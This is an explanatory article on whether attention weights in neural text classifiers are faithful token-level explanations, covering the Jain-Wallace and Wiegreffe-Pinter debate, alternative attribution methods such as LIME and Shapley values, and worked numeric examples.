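# Attention weights as model-agnostic, token-level explanations of individual predictions

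## Attention weights and other ways to score tokens

Attention is a component of most neural networks that process text. It assigns each input token a non-negative attention weight, with the weights summing to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' vectors. The weights are easy to draw as a heatmap, and people who build or use text classifiers often treat the darkest words as the ones the prediction depends on. Researchers disagree about whether this is justified, and the most direct dispute is between *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019).

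A token attribution scores each input token by how much it mattered to one particular prediction. Attention weights are one candidate for this score, and the model already computes them when it makes the prediction. The others (leave-one-out, gradients, LIME and Shapley values) take extra computation.

### From text to weights

Before a network processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The network looks up each token's embedding, a vector learned in training. Later layers turn the embeddings into hidden states, with one vector per position. The hidden state at "brilliant" starts from the embedding of "brilliant", but it usually also includes information from the surrounding words. This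 spread of information between positions is called mixing.

Attention came out of machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one hidden state per source word instead and computed a fresh weighted average of them for each word of the translation. The network first gives each hidden state $h_t$ a score $e_t$ for how well it matches a query, a vector that stands for what the network is computing at that moment. A softmax then turns the scores into weights, and the weights produce the average:

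$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

If the four tokens in "the plot was brilliant" have scores of 0, 0.69, 0 and 1.79, the exponentials of those scores are about 1, 2, 1 and 6. These add up to 10, so the weights are 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, and one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Weights also cannot be negative, so they cannot separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) point out in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*.

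Two ways of computing the scores recur in the literature. Additive scoring, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, passes the hidden state and the query $q$ through a small network with learned parameters $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)$$

Scaled dot-product scoring multiplies the two vectors component by component, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length $m$:

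$$e_t = \frac{h_t \cdot q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division with a calculation. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two vectors of length 64 has variance 64 and a standard deviation of 8. Scores that large would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, so the network would barely learn. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the choice between the two scoring functions made little difference.

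People have read attention weights as importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights and saw, for example, that when the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area" and then moved back one word at a time. In their account, however, a weight reflects the importance of a hidden state, which holds information about the whole sentence with a focus on the words around its position. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention an important way to explain neural models, but "at least for tasks with an alignment" between input and output, such as translation or summarization. That description doesn't cover classification tasks such as sentiment analysis, because a sentiment label has no counterpart word in the review.

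### Two architectures

Most of the early experiments used a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and updates its hidden state at each step, with gates that control how much it keeps. The bidirectional version runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left and joins their states at each position, so the hidden state at "plot" depends on "brilliant" too. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer with parameters $\theta$ turns the average into a prediction, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. In question answering, the query comes from the question, while classifiers of single texts use learned parameters instead. Jain and Wallace trained such models on texts ranging from film-review sentences of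 19 tokens on average to hospital discharge summaries of more than 2,000, and Wiegreffe and Pinter reproduced the set-up. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also trained models in which each hidden state comes from its own token alone, so that tokens don't mix before the attention layer.

The final layer of this architecture permits a rearrangement that makes it easy to reason about. Since $\theta$ multiplies a weighted average, one can move the multiplication inside the sum:

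$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Each position has a token score $s_t$, which is positive if its hidden state favours the positive class and negative if it favours the negative class. The output before $\sigma$ is applied is the attention-weighted sum of these scores.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has no recurrent part. In the version of Vaswani and colleagues, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its current hidden state, each through a learned matrix. The query of one position meets the keys of the others in a scaled dot product, the softmax produces weights, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, the formula reads

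$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each such computation is called a head. Their network ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, with keys of length 64, and stacked six layers in its encoder (the part that processes the input). After the attention step, each layer applies a further small network to every position separately. Residual connections add each step's input to its output, so information already at a position can reach the next layer without passing through any attention weight. In the decoder, the part that generates text, a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Machine Learning* (2025) still presents the transformer using the same dot-product formula.

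The two architectures produce very different numbers of attention weights. For "the plot was brilliant", the LSTM classifier produces four. A six-layer encoder with eight heads per layer produces a four-by-four grid in each of its 48 heads, or 768 weights, and someone has to choose how to reduce them to four. Transformer classifiers commonly make their prediction from one special token added to the text, as the single-layer model of Lopardo and colleagues does. In that model, only the weights computed from the special token's query affect the output, which leaves one row per head.

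### Leave-one-out, gradients, LIME and Shapley values

The most direct way to score a token is leave-one-out, which removes the token, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label and found that scores can be negative, which means that the model does better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82. Leave-one-out can also mislead. Suppose a classifier's probability for a positive review is 0.2 on "not good", 0.9 on "good", 0.4 on "not" and 0.5 on an empty text. In "not good", "not" scores 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and "good" scores 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The method treats "good" as a negative word because it only tests the word alongside "not".

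Gradient methods change a token's embedding slightly rather than removing the token. The derivative of the class score with respect to the embedding measures how sensitive the score is to such changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to image classifiers, where a single backward pass through the network yields the map for a whole image, and *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied it to words. The derivative is a vector with one entry per embedding dimension, so it must be reduced to one number, commonly its length (the norm) or its dot product with the embedding (gradient times input). Of these two, only gradient times input can be negative, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that the variants can contradict one another on the same text. Jain and Wallace blocked the gradient at the attention module, so their scores show how the prediction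 responds to a token while the attention weights stay fixed.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one around a single input. For text, the procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) is to make many copies of the text with random words missing, record the model's output on each, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients are the attributions. The method is model-agnostic in the sense that it treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from the message headers. One weakness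 of LIME is that the copies are random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of the uncertainty in LIME's scores to that sampling. Another is that the fitted model is linear, and a sum of separate word effects can't fully capture a negation. In the invented example, a linear fit that weights all four texts equally gives "good" +0.1 and "not" −0.4, but it predicts 0.35 for "not good" where the classifier outputs 0.2.

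Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For text, one imagines adding the tokens one by one in some order, notes how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives, and averages over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the equivalent sum over subsets $S$ of the full set of tokens $F$:

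$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

In the example, "good" adds 0.4 when it is added first and −0.2 when it is added after "not", so its average is +0.1. The same calculation gives "not" −0.4. The two values sum to −0.3, which is the difference between the empty text's score of 0.5 and the full text's 0.2. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have it, give zero to absent inputs, and never lower an input's score when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also derive the sample weights that make a LIME-style regression recover Shapley values.

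Computing Shapley values exactly generally means evaluating every subset of the tokens. A film review of 179 tokens, the average length in one of Jain and Wallace's data sets, has about $10^{54}$ subsets, so in practice people estimate the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists weighted regression, sampling, and shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Sampling, like LIME, is a black-box method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. But the scores depend on what one chooses to give the model in place of an absent token.

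### Measuring how far apart two results are

Total variation distance (TVD) compares two predictions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i}-\hat{y}_{2i}|$$

If the probability of the positive class falls from 0.864 to 0.800, that of the negative class rises from 0.136 to 0.200, and the TVD is ½(0.064 + 0.064) = 0.064. With two classes, the TVD is the absolute change in either class's probability.

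Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two attention distributions. It measures how far each lies from their midpoint $\bar{\alpha} = (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/2$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}[\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,r] = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{r_t}$$

If "the" and "brilliant" swap their weights of 0.10 and 0.60, the midpoint for each is 0.35. The two halves of the formula are then equal, and the JSD is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.35) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.35) = 0.198. The maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69) for text of any length, reached when the two distributions put their weight on entirely different tokens.

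Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares two rankings of the same tokens. It is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four tokens make six pairs, so if two rankings differ only by a swap of neighbours, τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no correspondence, and −1 means a complete reversal. Ties, such as "the" and "was" at 0.10 each, require a corrected version. Every pair counts equally, so the order of two irrelevant words affects τ as much as the order of the top two, a shortcoming that Jain and Wallace concede.

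### Two models with the same heatmap

Two hypothetical sentiment classifiers, A and B, each have one attention layer and the weighted-sum output described above. Given "the plot was brilliant", both produce the attention weights from the softmax example, but their token scores differ.

| Token | Attention weight, A and B | Token score $s$ in A | Token score $s$ in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0 | 1.8 |
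| plot | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| was | 0.10 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| brilliant | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.87 |

In model A the weighted sum is 0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.60 × 3.0 = 1.85, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.864 for a positive review. In model B it is 0.10 × 1.8 + 0.20 × 1.9 + 0.10 × 1.8 + 0.60 × 1.87 = 1.862, a probability of 0.866. The predictions are less than 0.002 apart in TVD, and the JSD between the attention distributions is exactly zero. The two attention heatmaps are therefore identical, with "brilliant" darkest in both, but they may not mean the same thing for A as for B.

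## Deciding what the weights are supposed to show

Suppose we drop the hidden state at "brilliant" from the weighted average and rescale the other three weights to sum to 1. Model A's probability of a positive review falls from 0.864 to 0.531, while model B's falls only from 0.866 to 0.864. Someone who takes the shared heatmap to mean that the output depended on the state at this word is therefore right about A but wrong about B. If they take it to mean only that the word helps in guessing the sentiment, they are right in both cases, because that claim is about the sentence rather than either model. Much of the disagreement over attention comes from judging the same weights against different claims, and one phrase of Wiegreffe and Pinter's has at least three readings.

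### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that there is a sense in which attention provides a "meaningful model-agnostic interpretation of tokens in an instance". "Model-agnostic" already had an established use concerning access to the model. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) applied it to methods that, like LIME, treat the model as a black box. They preferred such methods largely for practical reasons. A team can replace its classifier without retraining the people who read the explanations, and it can compare two candidate models using the same kind of chart. They used bar charts of word weights to explain the predictions of a logistic regression on single words and an LSTM on sentence embeddings for the sentence "This is not bad." For the LSTM, both "not" and "bad" had positive weights, since only the two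 together make the sentence positive.

Attention can't be model-agnostic in this sense, because one has to open the model to read the weights, and the model must have an attention layer, which a logistic regression lacks. Ribeiro and colleagues list attention-based networks, along with decision trees and sparse linear models, among the "interpretable" models to which they offer an alternative. These requirements settle the question without an experiment. They limit where one can use attention, but they don't determine whether the weights are accurate for the models that have them.

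Wiegreffe and Pinter used "model-agnostic" to mean that attention weights transfer from one model to another. They imposed an LSTM's attention weights on the guided MLP, a small classifier that processes each token without its neighbours, and concluded that the weights contain a measure of token importance that doesn't depend on the model. To support such a claim, the receiving model has to do better with the imposed weights than with either equal weights or weights it learns itself. It should also differ in architecture from the model that supplied the weights, because transfer between similar models would be unsurprising. Even then, calling the weights model-agnostic would require success with several receiving models. The imposed weights might also help because their pattern reveals the LSTM's prediction, which is based on the whole text, so this explanation has to be ruled out.

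"Model-agnostic" could also mean that the scores don't depend on the explanation method, though "method-agnostic" would be a better word. If attention, gradients and leave-one-out rank the tokens in the same order, the ranking is not an artefact of any one of them. This agreement is the first property that Jain and Wallace expect of a faithful explanation. Testing for it would require rank correlations between attention and the other methods on the same model and texts, as well as correlations among the other methods, which show how much agreement one can reasonably expect. Jain and Wallace admit that how strong the correlation must be is subjective, and that gradients are not a ground truth.

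*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the work that followed the two 2019 papers and finds that even this requirement, that attribution methods agree with each other, is in dispute. Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted it, but Neely and colleagues (2021) then found only slight agreement among attribution methods in general and concluded that consistency between them should not be a criterion at all. Agreement is hard to interpret in any case, because two methods can agree by sharing a fault, and when they disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

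### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that many papers conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. To show the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

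Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Correct labels don't help either, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Even if users make better decisions with an explanation, that isn't evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these heatmaps, even though the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

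Because faithfulness had no standard definition, Jacovi and Goldberg reconstructed the assumptions behind the existing tests. The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so similar cases should get similar explanations. The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that erase the top-ranked tokens depend on this assumption.

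Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's argument under the prediction assumption because it compares two heatmaps for one input and one output. They place Wiegreffe and Pinter's mainly under the model assumption because it compares separately trained models. All three assumptions are open to doubt. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result, which is hard to reconcile with the model assumption. The linearity assumption fails on negations such as "not good".

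An explanation is always an approximation, so anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and argue for judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. That seems the right standard for attention too. But they left the formal criteria to future work, and two years later Bibal and colleagues still described the evaluation of faithfulness as an open question.

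### The dispute over uniqueness

Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review that a model scores at 0.01. The attention heatmap suggests that the word "waste" is largely responsible. They then construct weights that fall on entirely different words, most notably "was", and the model still outputs 0.01 with everything else held constant. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the score.

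The strongest form of this argument concerns the word "because". Saying that the output was negative because the model attended to "waste" implies that the output would have changed if the model had attended elsewhere. If it would have stayed the same, the statement is false, even if it sounds sensible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". The model computed one set of weights, using a component trained together with the rest of the model, and used those weights to make its prediction. Other weights might have led to the same output, but the model didn't use them. They add that such alternatives are unsurprising, because a binary classifier reduces a whole review to a single number.

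The weighted-sum form of the output makes this last point exact. With the token scores $s_t$ held fixed, a set of weights on $n$ tokens reproduces the output $c$ if it satisfies

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = 1, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t s_t = c, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0$$

These are two equations in $n$ unknowns. A softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so the weights can always shift slightly in any direction the equations allow. Unless all the token scores are equal, the solutions form a family with $n - 2$ dimensions, or 177 for a review of 179 tokens. Any text of three or more tokens therefore has alternative weights, so their existence alone is not evidence against attention.

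The strength of Jain and Wallace's argument depends on how different the alternative weights can be. In model A, any weights that keep the sum at 1.85 must leave at least 0.54 on "brilliant". In model B, one can put 0.62 on "plot", 0.38 on "the" and nothing on "brilliant", and the sum is still 1.862. The argument therefore works against a heatmap from B but is weak against one from A. Their experiments with adversarial attention do look for distant alternatives, so the arithmetic alone is not a full reply to them.

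Jain and Wallace also concede that the alternative weights may reveal further explanations that are just as good, in which case attention would provide sufficient but not exhaustive rationales. They would prefer the model to highlight all the plausible explanations, but grant that a sufficient one may be acceptable in some scenarios and problematic in others. One is enough for a hospital coder who needs a single passage to justify a diagnosis, even if the summary has four more like it. But an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses gendered pronouns needs an exhaustive account, because a pronoun can influence the prediction without appearing in the heatmap. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) penalised attention to such words during training. The models kept using the words even though they no longer appeared in the heatmaps.

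However, the concession probably doesn't cover "waste" and "was", since "was" is not a sufficient reason for a bad review. More likely, the hidden state at "was" may contain information from "waste" and the words around it, so that both heatmaps reflect the same evidence at different positions. Jain and Wallace suspect this too. If they are right, the second heatmap is not a competing explanation in terms of words, and the mistake is to treat positions as words.

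Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree with Jain and Wallace about faithfulness less than their papers' titles suggest. They agree that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, attention doesn't reveal how the model gets from input to output. But they insist that the alternative weights come from a trained model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately. They also deny that every explanation has to be faithful. Under definitions they take from Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl, a plausible reconstruction of the decision is enough, no matter how many others exist. Human judges have to decide whether a reconstruction is plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter fault Jain and Wallace for not consulting any, but didn't consult any themselves and left that to future work.

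Grimsley and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, reject the causal framing of the whole dispute. They argue that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation, because one can't isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the network. If they are right, their argument also undermines experiments that replace the attention weights and interpret the results causally, including Jain and Wallace's.

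### Why use attention when other methods exist?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe that most papers in the debate aim to find the input tokens that mattered most to a prediction. These papers also share an intended user, though they often leave the user unnamed. This user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness and cares less about plausibility. For this goal and user, they find no argument in favour of attention.

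Their reason is that input attribution methods such as gradients, which they call saliency methods, typically account for the whole computation from the token embeddings to the output. An attention weight reflects one point in that computation, where information from different tokens may already have been mixed. They find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients, and ask why researchers don't just use the gradients. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one extra backward pass and about one line of code.

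Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method. They warn that erasing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the text is odd, not because the word is important. They also accept that attention may be useful for other purposes. For example, they cite Strout and colleagues (2019), who found that attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster than random or unguided attention did.

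Bibal and colleagues offer two replies. First, models learn attention to improve performance anyway, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as explanations, without additional tools. Second, the debate has led researchers to develop models whose attention explains more, for example by tying each hidden state more closely to its own token or by training attention to match human choices. Neither reply answers the objection directly. A convenient explanation still has to be accurate, and improvements to specially trained models don't help someone who has a heatmap from an ordinary one. Bibal and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that gradient methods and LIME can also mislead, so agreement with them doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. But that doesn't strengthen the case for attention. A developer who can read a model's attention weights can usually compute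 its gradients too, and has little reason to rely on the weights alone.

### Informative about the task or about the model

A transfer test doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the donor model, because the receiving model gets only the text and the donor's attention weights. If models A and B produced identical heatmaps for every review, they would pass or fail together, even though the prediction depends on the state at "brilliant" in only one of them. A pass shows that the highlighted tokens are informative about the task. It may also make it somewhat more likely that the donor relied on them, since training favours weights that reduce the donor's errors.

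The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to predict like the originals but with very different attention weights. On three of four data sets, the guided MLP performed worse with those weights than with the ordinary ones. They took this as a sign that the adversarial weights are inferior explanations. That is a reasonable claim about the task, but the models did compute and use these weights, and the MLP's worse performance can't show that the weights misdescribe those models.

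*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) contains a clear case of text that is informative without being faithful. The paper describes a convolutional network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns diagnosis and procedure codes, with a separate set of attention weights for each of 8,922 codes. For each of 100 randomly sampled predicted codes, four methods each picked the most important four-word sequence in the summary. A physician saw these sequences with five words of context on either side, without knowing which method had picked which, and selected every snippet that adequately explained the code. The physician could also mark some as highly informative.

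| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The description method selects the words in the summary that most resemble the official description of the code. It doesn't use the network, so its snippets can be faithful to the network only by chance, yet the physician found them about as informative as those from attention. Mullenbach and colleagues note that the comparison slightly favours this method, because they left out cases in which no words matched the description, about 12% of the test set. The sample is also small: with 100 codes, a score of 46 has a standard error of about 5, so the study can't show which of the top two methods is better. It also relies on one physician's judgement.

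Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to reproduce these figures. The surviving annotations no longer recorded which method had produced each snippet, so they rebuilt the methods and matched the snippets as well as they could. The network without attention rose from 36 to 46. Attention rose from 46 to 54 and overtook the description method, which stayed at 48, so the order of the top two is not stable.

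Wood-Doughty and colleagues then trained simple linear models to imitate a variant of the attention network, and used the linear coefficients as explanations. They measured faithfulness by how closely the linear models' outputs matched the network's, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.79. To measure plausibility, they trained a classifier to predict the physician's ratings, and it was right about 67% of the time. The classifier rated 65 of 99 snippets from the linear models as informative, against 48 from the network's attention, but the uncertainty intervals overlap after accounting for the classifier's errors. The faithfulness measure is also limited, because two models can give similar outputs while relying on different words.

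Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) report that a leading system for predicting medical codes was more accurate than human coders, but that using it still required professional coders' expertise, given the state of explanation methods (*Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans Annotate Medical Codes?*).

Someone with a heatmap has to decide which claim to make about it before choosing a test.

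| Claim | Standard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on any model | Black-box access | List what the method requires; attention fails |
| The weights reflect what determined this model's output | Faithful | Remove highly weighted tokens or hidden states and measure the change in output |
| Very different weights would have changed the output | Faithful, in Jain and Wallace's sense | Search for distant weights that preserve the prediction |
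| The weights help a different model | Transfer | Impose them on that model and compare with equal weights and with its own |
| Other methods rank the tokens in the same order | Agreement | Correlate the rankings, and compare with how well the other methods agree among themselves |
| People find the highlighted words convincing | Plausible | Have people rate them without knowing the method |

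## Testing whether other weights give the same prediction

Swapping the attention weights of "the" and "brilliant", a change with a JSD of 0.198, reveals a difference between models A and B that the heatmap can't show. A's probability of a positive review falls from 0.864 to 0.587, but B's falls only from 0.866 to 0.861.

Researchers have tested substitute weights on trained models in several ways, such as giving every token an equal weight or training a second model that attends to other tokens. How to interpret the results depends on whether the model trained with the substitute weights, because only then can it learn to work around them.

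### Equal weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their LSTM classifier with each of the $n$ weights fixed at $1/n$, so that the attention layer averages the hidden states. They compared the two versions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the positive class.

| Data set | Task | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Does a discharge summary carry the code for diabetes? | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
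| Anemia | Chronic or acute anemia, from a discharge summary | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | Sentiment of a film review | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | Sentiment of a single sentence from a film review | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On the last three data sets, learned attention adds almost nothing. For such cases, Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news data sets from their other experiments and kept SST as a borderline case. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's evidence. If classifying AG News hardly requires attention, then being able to scramble a classifier's attention weights without much effect on its predictions is little evidence about attention in general.

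But the rule is about the task, and a particular trained model may depend on its weights even when the task doesn't require them. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) ran both versions of the test in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. On Yelp reviews, where their model was 66.7% accurate, training with equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, while imposing equal weights on a model trained with its own weights lowered it by 6.3 points. The decreases were 0.8 and 6.3 points on IMDb, and 0.1 and 0.7 points on AG News, so excluding AG News looks right under either version.

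Someone with a heatmap from an existing model needs the version of the test without retraining, which also takes less compute. If accuracy holds up with equal weights, the model doesn't need to weight tokens unequally, and there is little reason to treat the heatmap as an explanation. If accuracy falls, the weights matter to the model's performance across the data set as a whole, but this doesn't establish that the darkest word in any one text is the important one.

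### Other random seeds

Two training runs on the same data produce different parameters, partly because the starting values are random, so some difference between their attention heatmaps is normal. Substitute weights should differ from the original weights by more than this before anyone draws conclusions from them. To measure the normal variation, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds and compared their attention weights with the original model's on each text.

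On SST the weights were surprisingly stable across seeds. On Diabetes, the weights for summaries without the diagnosis varied considerably between seeds, so it is less impressive that an adversary can also find distant weights for them. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few tokens are highly reliable signs of diabetes. The weights may vary on summaries without the diagnosis because those tokens are missing and the attention layer has nothing in particular to attend to.

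Seed variance provides a baseline for judging the adversaries, but it also limits what one can conclude from a heatmap. If retraining changes the weights, the heatmap describes one training run at most, and it would be a mistake to present it as showing which words classifiers of this kind rely on. It could still be faithful to that run, since models with different parameters may rely on different words. Stable weights don't prove faithfulness, because eight models could all give high weights to emotive adjectives while the hidden states at every other position encoded the same prediction, as they do in model B.

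### Shuffled weights

In their first substitution, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffle the model's own attention weights among the tokens. They compute the hidden states for each text once, then shuffle the weights 100 times. After each shuffle, they recompute the prediction and record its TVD from the original. They then take the median of the 100 values.

Four tokens are few enough to try every shuffle. In model A, the median change in the probability is 0.24, because most shuffles move the large weight away from "brilliant". In model B, no shuffle changes the probability by more than about 0.005.

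Many of the texts in Jain and Wallace's data sets gave results like model B's. The median change in the prediction was often small even where one token had held a large share of the weight. For the review in which "waste" stood out, it was 0.006. In the weighted-sum form of the output, a prediction of 0.01 corresponds to a sum of about −4.6. If a typical shuffle moves the prediction by only 0.006, the sum stays between about −5.5 and −4.1 wherever the large weights land. The hidden states throughout the review must therefore be strongly negative, including those at words with no sentiment of their own. The model would still have classified the review as negative if the large weight on "waste" had been almost anywhere else in the text.

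Diabetes was again an exception. For summaries that the model classed as diabetic, shuffling changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace regard this behaviour as intuitive but rare.

If shuffling the weights leaves a prediction unchanged, we can't attribute the prediction to the weight on the highlighted token. A large change shows that the placement of the weights matters for this text, but it doesn't isolate any single token's contribution, because a shuffle moves all the weights at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that detaching the weights from the parameters that compute them degrades the model. The attention layer may never produce weights like the shuffled ones.

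### Searching for the most distant weights

Random shuffles only sample the alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for the worst case. For each text, they look for $k$ sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$ that lie as far as possible from the model's own weights $\hat\alpha$, and from each other, while the prediction stays almost the same:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha]+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}[\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}]$$

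$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}[\hat y(\alpha^{(i)}),\hat y(\hat\alpha)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } i$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers can add up to a larger TVD. In practice, a penalty of weight 500 on any excess replaces the hard limit, and the problem is solved by gradient steps. The result for each text is the largest JSD among the sets of weights whose predictions stay within the tolerance.

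In the running example, this measure clearly separates the two models. Model B's token scores range only from 1.8 to 1.9, so every possible set of weights stays within the tolerance. The most distant set puts all the weight on "the" (or on "was") and has a JSD of 0.53. In model A, the most distant set within the tolerance leaves 0.59 on "brilliant" and moves the other 0.41 to "the", and its JSD is only 0.15.

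In Jain and Wallace's experiments, many texts had adversarial weights with a high JSD, often close to the maximum of 0.69. Weights concentrated on one token tended to be harder to replace than diffuse ones, but the trend was weak, and every data set had texts in which one token held a large weight and a very different set of weights still gave the same output. The summaries of diabetic patients were again an exception, with mostly low JSDs, while the search easily found distant weights for summaries without the diagnosis.

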